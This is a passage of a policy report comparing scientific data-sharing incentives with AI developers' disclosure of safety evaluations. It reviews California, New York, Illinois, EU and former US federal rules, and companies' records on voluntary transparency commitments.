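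Even the strongest supporters of sharing accepted part of the complaint. *Sharing Clinical Trial Data*, the medical editors' proposal of the same year, would have required anyone reusing a trial's data to cite the dataset by a unique identifier and explain how the new analysis differed from earlier ones. It also directed them to seek to collaborate with the people who had collected the data.

Collaboration works well when both sides want to ask a new question, but badly when the outsider wants to check the original finding, because the team being checked would help write the conclusions. Evans makes a similar point about long-running ecological studies, where nobody can repeat 30 years of fieldwork. He warns that lead scientists who control access to the data become "unaccountable gatekeepers of scientific consensus".

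The worry about parasites has since returned in another form. *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices* describes a surge since 2023 in formulaic papers based on large public health datasets, as generative AI made such papers quick to write. Some publishers now refuse papers based on open health datasets such as NHANES, a US health survey. This also hurts careful researchers, and the article recommends some control over who uses the data. Its sample of papers was deliberately chosen, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

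### Giving credit for data

The simplest remedy is to cite datasets as scientists cite papers. A survey of 1,329 scientists by Tenopir and colleagues, quoted in *Where, when, and how FAIR do data from aquatic mesocosm experiments*, found that 91.7% thought it important that users of their data cite it. Sharing also seems to bring the original paper a few more citations. The key study in *The academic impact of Open Science*, a review of the evidence, found that papers on gene activity with open data received 9% more citations than similar papers without it, which seems a small reward for weeks of work.

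Citation may not motivate US researchers much anyway. *The State of Open Data 2024* (Hahnel, Smith and Campbell, 2024) reports that in 2023 only 4.8% of US respondents said full data citation would give them the strongest reason to share data, while 10.2% chose a funder's requirement. Both figures are small, but the difference is consistent with the evidence that researchers respond to requirements.

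Data authorship would go further than citation by naming the producers of a dataset on later papers that use it, in a separate role from the people who did the new analysis. In the Tenopir survey, 59.7% of scientists expected to be co-authors on such papers. *Call for a fairer approach to authorship in publishing biomedical research* bases its case for more recognition on the work involved, including managing the data, maintaining the repository and handling requests. Unlike ordinary co-authors, producers in a separate role would not have to endorse conclusions they disagree with. But journals and universities would have to agree on what the role is worth. Goodey and Hardeman (2021), in *The State of Open Data 2021*, noted that a scheme backed by US medical schools and the *New England Journal of Medicine* had yet to be widely adopted, and that 65% of respondents had never received any credit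 for sharing.

NIH has tried to create a measure of data sharing that promotion committees could use. It ran a $1 million contest for a "data-sharing index", or S-index, modelled on the h-index, which summarises a scientist's papers and citations. NIH announced the winners on 24 July (National Eye Institute, *NIH announces winners of S-index Challenge to advance data sharing*, 2026). The $400,000 first prize went to a team that built a website for measuring the impact of shared datasets. NIH has said it will keep exploring the idea with researchers and others, but it has not announced whether or when it will use an index in its own funding decisions.

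*How Many Researchers Has Your Data Enabled?* (Sakal, 2026), an entry that received an honourable mention, shows how such an index could work. It counts the different people who have cited any of a researcher's datasets, excluding each dataset's own authors. Suppose Ann, Ben and Carl cite a scientist's first dataset, and Carl and Dina cite her second. Her index is four, because Carl counts once, and it stays at four if Ann writes 20 more papers with the data. In a pilot with 13,627 researcher profiles, Sakal found that the index was higher among scientists who invested in sharing. It also identified some scientists whose data many people used but whom the usual measures missed.

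A single paper with 300 authors could add up to 300 points to the index, so one citation from a large consortium could outweigh dozens from small laboratories, although Sakal describes the index as difficult to game. Any index based on reuse also has a timing problem, because a scientist who needs a permanent job within three years will get little from it if outside use peaks five years after release.

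### What researchers say and what they do

Researchers give many reasons for withholding data besides credit. *Exploratory Insights into Barriers and Open Practices for Computational Reproducibility* (133 completed responses, mostly from Europe) found that 60% named lack of time as a barrier and 44% named insufficient funding. *Investigating the practices and preferences of health scholars* traces disputes over data ownership back to 1996, when genome scientists first agreed on rules for open release. It also lists fears of misuse and loss of control.

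Protecting participants' privacy is often a good reason to withhold data, but its importance varies by field. In *Education researchers' beliefs and barriers towards data sharing*, respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). On average, they gave 2.86 to the statement that sharing might make a participant identifiable and 3.81 to the statement that someone reusing the data might misinterpret it. They agreed more strongly that sharing is good for science (5.33) than that it is good for their careers (4.16).

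Surveys like these record only the reasons people are willing to give. Few scientists will admit that they fear someone will find a mistake, although *Open research practices* includes this among the common objections to sharing. Some scientists have lost the data or moved on. When Evans looked up the contact addresses for his 67 public datasets, only a few years after publication, 13 no longer worked.

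Studies of behaviour are better evidence of which reasons matter. Evans found that ecologists had archived only two datasets from long-running studies before three of the four journals he examined began requiring open data at the same time. They archived most of the other 70 soon afterwards, even though they could have published in journals without the requirement. This suggests that fear of scooping was not decisive, but Evans did not count authors who went elsewhere, so he may have missed the most worried ones. Still, many researchers who had not shared voluntarily did so once these journals required it.

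Acciai, Schneider and Nielsen (2023), in *Estimating social bias in data sharing behaviours*, ran one of the few experiments on why researchers withhold data. They emailed 1,634 researchers who had stated in leading journals that their data were available on request, posing as future doctoral students with varying names and universities. Of those contacted, 884 replied, but only 226 (14% of the total) sent data or said they were willing to. Among researchers who opened emails that appeared to come from US universities, those who saw a Chinese name were seven percentage points less likely to reply than those who saw an Anglo-Saxon one (95% confidence interval 1 to 13 points). This is modest evidence of bias, because the team had not registered replies as an outcome in advance, and their planned tests of willingness to share did not confirm a bias. But hardly any scientist would tell a survey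 that they withheld data because of the requester's name, and the name would matter less if a repository with fixed access rules handled requests.

### What AI developers have to lose

Some of these motives also apply to AI developers. Charnock and colleagues list reasons why a frontier developer might limit what outside evaluators see. Because they are outside researchers, their list covers what a company could reasonably fear, which may differ from what matters most to its managers.

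For AI developers, the closest equivalent to being scooped is a rival learning how they train, design and test their models. An evaluator who works for several developers could pass on this knowledge by accident. Some kinds of access to a model could also help competitors. Charnock and colleagues give the example of log-probabilities, the scores a model assigns to each possible next piece of text, which a skilled outsider can use to work out details of the model's size and structure. A company could lose part of its lead in a very large market, which is a bigger loss than a scientist's scooped paper.

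The strength of this motive depends on the layer of evaluation data. In the hypothetical chemistry test, a rival might learn from the methods how to get better results from a model, and full transcripts show how the model reasons. Without the questions, the item results contain no recipe for a weapon and almost nothing a competitor could copy, though they would reveal the 50 refusals that weaken the company's conclusion. If a company won't share even these results with a trusted outsider, trade secrecy is not a convincing explanation, though habit or a cautious legal department might be.

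Fear of bad publicity is a more likely reason. Charnock and colleagues mention that a company's reputation could suffer if worrying behaviour became public. The company could lose customers, and detailed results could also give a regulator grounds to act or an injured person evidence for a lawsuit. A university scientist whose data turn out to contain an error may be embarrassed and have to correct a paper, but rarely faces anything comparable. The closest match in medicine is a company that sponsors a trial of its own drug. Companies also have the most reason to hide their most serious findings, which outsiders most need to see.

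Developers also have to stop dangerous material in transcripts from spreading and keep test questions out of training data. NIH grant holders rarely have to consider either, since another analysis of a heart trial doesn't spoil the data for the next person. (The public health datasets that publishers now distrust are a partial exception.)

Some of the excuses biomedical researchers gave for withholding data are weaker for AI developers. Most safety tests involve no patients, though some include people who provide a human comparison or reuse conversations from a company's users. The results already exist as computer files, so preparing them should usually take less work than preparing a clinical dataset, though someone must still redact dangerous passages. Charnock and colleagues expect a strain on staff, who would have to set up secure access and supervise evaluators. They suggest a dedicated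 contact person and standard terms to reduce the work. AI also has a problem similar to lost data, because outsiders can't rerun tests on a model once its developer withdraws it. For this reason, Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to older versions.

### Outside evaluators want credit too

Outside evaluators are the people in AI most like grant holders, especially academics and non-profit groups whose reputations depend on what they publish. A good set of test questions can take experts months to write, and evaluators can use it for a new paper each time a developer releases a model. Publishing the questions would earn citations but might ruin the test, so evaluators have both a selfish and a scientific reason to keep them private. An embargo on other people's use of the results for each question would address the selfish reason, much as it did for geneticists.

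Evaluators also need developers' permission to see unreleased models, so they may worry about losing future access if they publish a damaging result. Whether they may publish at all depends on the terms of access, which vary between companies. NIH-funded researchers have the opposite incentive, at least in principle, because their funder asks them to share.

### Which fears can an embargo or restricted access answer?

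The two standard compromises from medicine address different motives for withholding data. Nobody has measured these effects among AI developers, so the table gives a judgement about each.

| Reason for withholding | Embargo | Restricted access |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals could copy methods | Helps if it lasts until the methods are out of date | Helps, if evaluators keep rivals' secrets apart |
| Evaluators want to publish first | Helps | Helps only if the terms let them publish |
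| Questions could leak into training data | Helps only if the test has been retired | Helps |
| Transcripts contain dangerous knowledge | Doesn't help | Helps, if the recipient is secure |
| Bad results could hurt sales | Delays the harm until after launch | Helps while the results stay confidential |
| Results could lead to lawsuits or penalties | Delays them at most | Helps little if the recipient is a regulator |
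| Sharing takes staff time | Doesn't help | Adds work |

A company worried about its launch would welcome an embargo on its safety data, but embargoes serve the public less well in AI than in medicine. A trial's data are still useful two years later, because doctors will probably still be prescribing the drug. A frontier model may have been replaced by then, and people will already have made the decisions that its safety evaluation should have informed.

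Restricted access addresses more of the fears, and other industries have long used it. Charnock and colleagues point to accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and on-site rooms where auditors read documents they cannot take away. They think such measures can probably handle the security risks. They also note that companies often accept outside assessments that no law requires, which suggests that the benefits can already outweigh the drawbacks. But a company that volunteers can also choose what to show and stop when the results become uncomfortable.

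Neither arrangement does much to reduce fear of the consequences of a bad result, but a rule that applies to every developer could reduce part of it. Pham-Kanter and colleagues suggest that NIH's policies worked partly because everyone had to share, so scientists who withheld data no longer gained an advantage over those who didn't. If only one AI company publishes its model's failures, it may look more dangerous than competitors that have worse models but report less. If every company had to publish the same details, customers could compare the models, and only companies with unusually bad results would lose sales. Those companies would still have strong reasons to resist the rule, as would any company whose transcripts could be used against it in court.

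## Which rules already require AI developers to disclose safety evaluations?

Some rules already bind every large AI developer, but most require only summaries of safety evaluations. California's law has applied since January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act goes further, requiring companies that sign it to give the regulator a few samples of model output from each test. None of these rules requires a company to publish full transcripts or results for individual test items.

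### California's SB 53

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started training a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. A smaller developer's report only needs to include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. It can include all this in its system card.

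The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime largely on its own, or escaping control. A test of whether a chatbot gives harmful advice to suicidal users would normally fall outside the law.

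The law doesn't set a minimum level of detail for a summary. The company in the hypothetical chemistry test could probably comply by reporting the 45% without mentioning the 50 refusals, and perhaps by writing only that the model stayed below its threshold for concern.

A company also has a lot of control over which tests it must summarise, because the duty covers assessments carried out under its safety framework, and the company writes that framework itself. It must follow the framework and publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days of any material change. An NIH researcher with a DMS plan is in a similar position, except that NIH has to approve the plan and no California official approves the framework.

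A company does not have to publish a report on a model it uses only internally, because the law counts a model as deployed only when someone outside the company can use it. For these models, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public cannot get these summaries through a records request.

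Companies may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. But a company that has to publish only a summary will seldom need to redact anything, because it can leave out an awkward detail without explaining why.

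No official has the job of comparing the summaries with the tests behind them, but the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable at the time. Staff who assess risks are probably the best check, since they may have read the transcripts. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company employees, explains that the law protects such staff from retaliation if they report a serious danger or a violation to the state's attorney general.

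Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* allows only the attorney general to sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Each fine is therefore at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to be fined. The section's penalties apply only to large developers, so a smaller one that publishes nothing faces no fine under it. Unlike the law on trial results, it has no explicit daily fine for delay.

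In its analysis of SB 53, the California State Assembly described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" that was much narrower than SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed this requirement.

### New York's RAISE Act and the missing test records

As passed by the legislature in June 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2025) required a large developer to record its specific tests and their results in enough detail "for third parties to replicate the testing procedure". The developer had to keep these records for as long as the model was in use and for five more years. Some summaries of New York's law say that developers must meet this replication standard, which was true of the June 2025 bill.

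New York has since repealed this duty. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the bill on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed those changes on 27 March 2026. The amending bill, published by the New York State Senate, replaces the whole original article. The new article does not mention replication, and it requires developers to keep information for five years only if they redacted it from a published document. The original duty may have formally applied for about a week, because the first version was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, the ninetieth day after it became law. The amendment signed on 27 March repealed that version and moved the law's start to 1 January 2027.

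Even the original bill required developers only to keep the test records, not to share them with outsiders. The attorney general could ask for a nearly unredacted copy of a developer's safety protocol, which described the testing procedure, but the bill did not mention access to the test records. Still, a court or an investigator can later demand records that a company must keep, and this protection is now much weaker. The amendment also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

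The remaining provisions of New York's law are close to California's, with the same thresholds, almost the same summaries and the same grounds for redaction. New York also requires the safety framework to describe the company's methods "in detail", which California's law doesn't require. A dedicated office inside New York's Department of Financial Services handles the law. Large developers must file a statement with this office identifying themselves, their main owners and their contact people, and the office publishes a list of those that have filed. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day. Outsiders will know which companies must report, but they still won't have a list of the tests each company planned.

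The office can also make regulations, and it may consider more reporting or publication requirements if they would serve safety and transparency. New York could therefore ask for item results without a new law, although a developer might argue in court that the legislature had deliberately removed a similar duty.

### Illinois adds an auditor

Illinois's governor signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The act requires the same public summaries as California's law, but in machine-readable form, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will make companies' claims easier to compare, but it won't verify them, because the format adds no information to the summaries.

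More importantly, the Illinois law requires an annual independent audit, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires one. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings.

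The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law's disclosure rules, including the duty to follow its own framework and the ban on misleading statements. The company must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for this. The law doesn't list transcripts or item results, but an auditor could hardly judge whether the 45% is misleading without them. A less demanding auditor might only confirm that the company ran the test and posted a summary, which the law doesn't clearly rule out. Much will therefore depend on the professional standards that develop for these audits.

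The company can require the auditor to work on its premises and can forbid copying and note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send the redacted version to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The public will therefore learn what the auditor concluded and what kind of information the auditor reviewed, but won't see the information itself. Fines are the same as in New York, and failing to have the audit done is also a violation.

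### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU's computing threshold is a tenth of California's. Kodama and Chen explain that a company must follow the AI Act's safety requirements if it has used at least 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model available in the EU. The European AI Office, the regulator, can grant exceptions.

The Act requires developers of these models to test them and keep technical documentation that describes their evaluation methods and results in detail. The AI Office can request this documentation. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) explains how to meet such duties. Signing it is voluntary, and Kodama and Chen list OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories to its safety chapter. Meta declined to sign. Companies that don't sign must show the regulator that they comply by other adequate means, and can expect more requests for information.

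Signatories send the AI Office a "Model Report" by the time they put a model on the EU market, or up to 15 business days later in some cases. The report must include the results of all evaluations relevant to the most serious risks. It must also explain what the tests involved, how the company ran and scored them, how it drew out the model's best performance, and how the scores compare with human scores. These details cover much of the STREAM reporting standard. The AI Office receives the report unredacted, except where national security law requires redactions.

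The code also requires more than any of the state laws. Under Measure 7.3 of the safety chapter, the company must provide at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation. It must also provide any other transcript that materially affects its understanding of a risk, and a larger random sample if the AI Office asks for one.

Five random samples from the chemistry test would probably show the AI Office that the model was refusing questions. With 50 refusals among 200 answers, the five would include at least one refusal about 77% of the time. But a score estimated from five answers would have a 95% margin of error of more than 40 percentage points either way. To check whether the 45% score was right, the AI Office would have to use its power to request more samples.

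The public gets only a summarised version of the report, which signatories publish if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove commercially sensitive information from it. The code also provides for independent outside evaluators, who should get adequate access to the model. Kodama and Chen report that the recommended time for this is at least 20 business days before release. A company can skip the outside evaluation if its new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier one.

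Kodama and Chen say enforcement begins in August 2026. Article 101 of the Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in revenue could be fined up to $300 million, which is 300 times the most California could collect for one violation.

### The federal rule that lasted 15 months

The United States briefly required some AI developers to report test results to the federal government. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order covered companies developing models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences such as DNA. They had to report their training plans, their protections against model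 theft, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

The order directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report to the government, but not to the public, the results of any red-team tests they had run on certain dangers, including help with biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, and self-replication. The order did not specify whether "results" meant scores or the records behind them.

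In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a regulation that would have made the reporting quarterly, but never finalized it. President Trump revoked the executive order that required the reports on 20 January 2025. A president can revoke an executive order alone, whereas a state law lasts until a legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or a federal law overrides it. Because the reports were confidential, there is also almost no public evidence of how fully companies complied during the 15 months the order was in force.

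### Proposals in Congress

No federal law has replaced the order. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the news site Transformer, describes three major proposals before Congress on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stricter state laws.

Members introduced the FRONTIER Act, the oldest of the three bills, in the House on 23 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Testing requirement in Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan has since revised it, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

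The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 19 November 2026) probably describes the same proposal. The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Of the three proposals, it comes closest to giving outsiders the underlying data, because on-site evaluators could presumably read transcripts and notice tests that the company left out of its system card. How much the public would learn depends on what the evaluators could copy and disclose.

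Other drafts are circulating. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published principles in October that would give the federal government a role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026). Later that month, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been sharing with lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could block stronger rules later.

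The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then has to start again.

### Summaries, samples and transcripts

The table compares the four sets of rules and the revoked order. "Large developers" are those above the states' thresholds for computing power and revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code | 2023 US order |
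|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, audits from 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | October 2023 to January 2025 |
| **Who owes evaluation data** | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers | Developers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations (10²³ for biology) |
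| **Owed to the public** | Summaries of risk assessments and results | Same as California | Same, machine-readable, plus a redacted audit report | A summarised report, where necessary | Nothing |
| **Owed to government** | Summaries of risks from internal use | Same as California | Same, plus the redacted audit report | Results, methods and at least five samples per evaluation | Red-team results |
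| **Deadline** | Release day; every three months for internal use | Same as California | Same; audit report within 30 days | Market launch, or up to 15 business days later | Ongoing |
| **Redactions** | Trade secrets, security, public safety, other laws | Same as California | Same as California | Commercial and security details, in the public version | None needed, as reports were confidential |
| **Who checks** | Attorney general | State office and attorney general | Independent auditor and attorney general | European AI Office | Commerce Department |
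| **Maximum fine for disclosure failures** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million | None set in the order |

No rule in force requires developers to routinely share all of their item results or transcripts with anyone. The EU code requires them to give the regulator a small sample. Illinois's auditors will probably see more from 2028, but only what they consider necessary, and they might not be allowed to take it away. None of these rules gives independent researchers a right to any of this data.

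NIH's 2003 standard did not count summary statistics as data, so by that standard the three state laws require no data sharing. They are closer to the US law on clinical trial results, but that law specifies what a summary must contain, while an AI developer can decide how much detail to give after seeing the results.

### What a true data-sharing rule would say

A real data-sharing rule would specify which data a company must share, because "results" can mean anything from one sentence to 200 transcripts. It would also give access to someone outside the government, because a regulator may have too few staff to regrade thousands of answers and may not want to embarrass a company it works with every week. Finally, it would let outsiders notice when a test is missing, which they can't do from public summaries alone.

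The following draft turns these points into a requirement specific enough to make predictions about:

Before running any safety evaluation that will inform a frontier model's release, a large frontier developer must register the evaluation with an independent repository. By release day, it must deposit the test items, the result for each item, full transcripts and the methods there. The developer may redact only hazardous or personal material, and must mark and justify each redaction. The repository must give regulator-approved assessors access within 30 days of a request and let them publish their conclusions. The regulator must check every deposit against the register and fine the developer 0.1% of its annual revenue for each week that a registered evaluation is missing or incomplete.

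The draft takes advance registration from clinical trials and outside control of access from the heart institute's repository. It requires the deposit by release day because promises to share later worked so poorly in medicine. The fine grows with delay, so a company can't pay once and withhold its transcripts. For the smallest company covered, with revenue of $500 million, the fine would be $500,000 a week.

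The permitted redactions deliberately exclude trade secrets, so developers could not withhold them. Companies would object that competitors could obtain their transcripts and methods, and approved assessors would need strict confidentiality terms to prevent this. A repository holding several companies' weapons tests would also attract thieves. Developers could instead store the most hazardous transcripts on their own premises and let assessors read them there, as Illinois allows for audits.

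The draft's weakest wording is "will inform the release", because a developer could run a test informally and register it only if the result was good. The register would then look complete, and probably only an employee or a search of the company's computer logs could reveal the missing test.

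## Have AI developers disclosed evaluation results when they said they would?

AI developers' own compliance record is better evidence about them than the record of grant holders, but it is short. Their main voluntary promises date from 2023 and 2024, and California's disclosure law took effect in January 2026. So far, the largest developers have usually published some evaluation results, though seldom enough for an outsider to check them. Many other companies have not published what they promised. Nobody can yet calculate a compliance rate for the legal duties from public information.

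### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The sixth commitment was to publish reports on their models that included the safety evaluations they had run, as far as they could responsibly disclose them.

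*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes/no indicators and scored all 16 companies on what they had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

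For the sixth commitment, all 16 companies had reported what their models could do, but only five got the point for reporting safety evaluations: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All five belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for leading developers. Its only other member at the time was Microsoft.

Wang and colleagues gave a company a zero when they found no public document showing that it had done what it said, so the 11 zeros do not mean that 11 companies broke their promise. A company may have run no safety tests, run them and kept the results private, or published them somewhere the search missed. The promise also may not have covered any of its models. The July 2023 version applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and the September version only to models more powerful than the company's own previous best. Some signatories mostly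 build on other companies' models and might never have released one that qualified.

For the other seven commitments, a lack of public evidence is an even weaker sign of noncompliance, because the companies had not agreed to publish such evidence. For example, only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Other companies might have shared information without announcing it.

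### The Seoul commitments

Twenty companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which came out of an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed, among other things, to publish a safety framework. In its framework, a company says which evaluation results it will disclose and to whom, but the framework doesn't contain the results themselves. It is easy to check whether a company has published one.

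*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that, as of November 2025, eight of the 20 companies that signed the commitments had no frontier safety framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counts 12 companies with frameworks but names only six without one. The difference seems to be IBM and Samsung Electronics, which signed the commitments but appear on neither list.

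The overall rate was therefore 12 of 20, or 60%, but it differed greatly between types of company. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published a framework, as had xAI. Of the other 13 signatories, five had. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reported that, as of June 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework and the French company Mistral had not published a full one.

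The leading developers kept this promise and most of the others didn't. The leaders may take such promises more seriously, but they also face more scrutiny and have more staff to write the documents.

### What the frameworks commit companies to disclose

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored what each company had committed to in the 12 frameworks. They used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework did not mention the practice, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than "we will". Other members of the team checked the scores for consistency.

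The overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These look terrible, but the standard is deliberately demanding, and a company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the 12 frameworks would still have scored only 54%. (SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.)

Scores ranged from 0% to 77% on the group of criteria covering the transparency of evaluation results. The promises varied, as four companies illustrate.

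| Company | Score for transparency of results | What it committed to disclose, and to whom |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 77% | Evaluation summaries to the public, government bodies, staff, its board and its outside oversight trust; notice to an authority if a model needs stronger protections |
| OpenAI | 64% | Public information on the factors behind major releases; summaries of test results that staff may request |
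| Microsoft | 64% | Public information on a model's capabilities and limitations; apparently, details of its safeguards to the Frontier Model Forum |
| Google DeepMind | 43% | An "aim" to inform governments if a model reaches a critical capability and poses a material risk to public safety |

Most of these commitments promise summaries rather than the underlying data. Anthropic also committed to sharing evaluation materials publicly, which earned it 50% on the criterion of whether outsiders could repeat its tests of safeguards. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference, and all scored 0% on that criterion.

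Google DeepMind's framework did not commit it to publishing evaluation results, but Wang and colleagues counted Google among the five companies that reported safety evaluations. Google had disclosed more than the framework required and could stop reporting these evaluations without breaching it. A forecast based only on whether companies keep their promises would miss such a change.

Companies can also rewrite a promise before anyone tests it. Stelling and colleagues found that some had made their commitments weaker or less specific in later versions, often without a record of changes that would let outsiders judge the reasons. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if their models came close to a danger threshold.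 Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had replaced it. A company could abandon a pledge to pause and still publish its test results. But a researcher who scored companies only on their current frameworks would miss any commitments they had dropped, just as NIH's latest data-sharing plans don't show which deadlines researchers have moved.

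### What companies publish

Two regular assessments cover companies' disclosures more broadly. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from training data to the effects of a model after release. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Among companies scored in both 2024 and 2025, Meta lost 29 points, OpenAI 14, Google 6 and Anthropic 5.

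The fall is hard to interpret because the team changed many of the indicators in 2025 and added new companies. The team also no longer relied only on reports that companies prepared for the index, and gathered the information itself for six companies, including Anthropic. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into reporting. Most of the indicators also do not concern safety evaluations.

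Wan and colleagues found that companies tended to test their flagship models widely and disclose evaluations of their abilities and risks, but often said little about their methods and gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. In the hypothetical chemistry test, a reader would know the score of 45% but not whether the model had already seen some of the answers.

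The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and more subjective. It covers nine companies, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence on 37 indicators and graded each company from A to F in six areas, using their own weights. The institute averaged the grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

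The companies generally did better on information sharing, one of the six areas, than they did overall. The information-sharing grade covers incident reporting, compliance with the Seoul commitments, companies' positions on regulation, and whether they endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company could therefore publish the results of every test it ran and still lose marks for its policy positions.

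| Company | White House commitments met (end of 2024) | Reported safety evaluations (end of 2024) | Overall framework score (2025) | Information-sharing grade (June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Yes | 34% | B+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | Yes | 33% | B- |
| Google DeepMind (first two columns: Google) | 77% | Yes | 20% | B- |
| Microsoft | 73% | No evidence found | 18% | Not graded |
| Meta | 67% | Yes | 21% | D+ |
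| xAI | Did not sign | Not scored | 16% | D |

Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top in every column. The order of the other companies depends on what the assessors measured. For example, Meta scored slightly higher than Google DeepMind for what it promised in its framework but much lower for information sharing. None of the columns shows the percentage of promised evaluation results that a company published, which is the figure needed for a forecast.

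### A model without a model card

The clearest individual case is xAI, which had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results but released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card (another name for a system card). Stelling and colleagues cite this as an example of a company not following through.

xAI published the final version of its framework in August 2025, a month after it released Grok 4, so any promise in force at the release was in a draft. Stelling and colleagues also note that the draft contained specific capability thresholds, that Grok 4's results on cyber evaluations exceeded them, and that xAI removed the thresholds from the final version. They do not show why xAI removed them, but nobody could later accuse the company of breaching thresholds it had never formally adopted.

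When a company releases a model without its card, the public doesn't get the results in time to judge the release. The company isn't necessarily hiding a bad result, since its staff may have been rushing.

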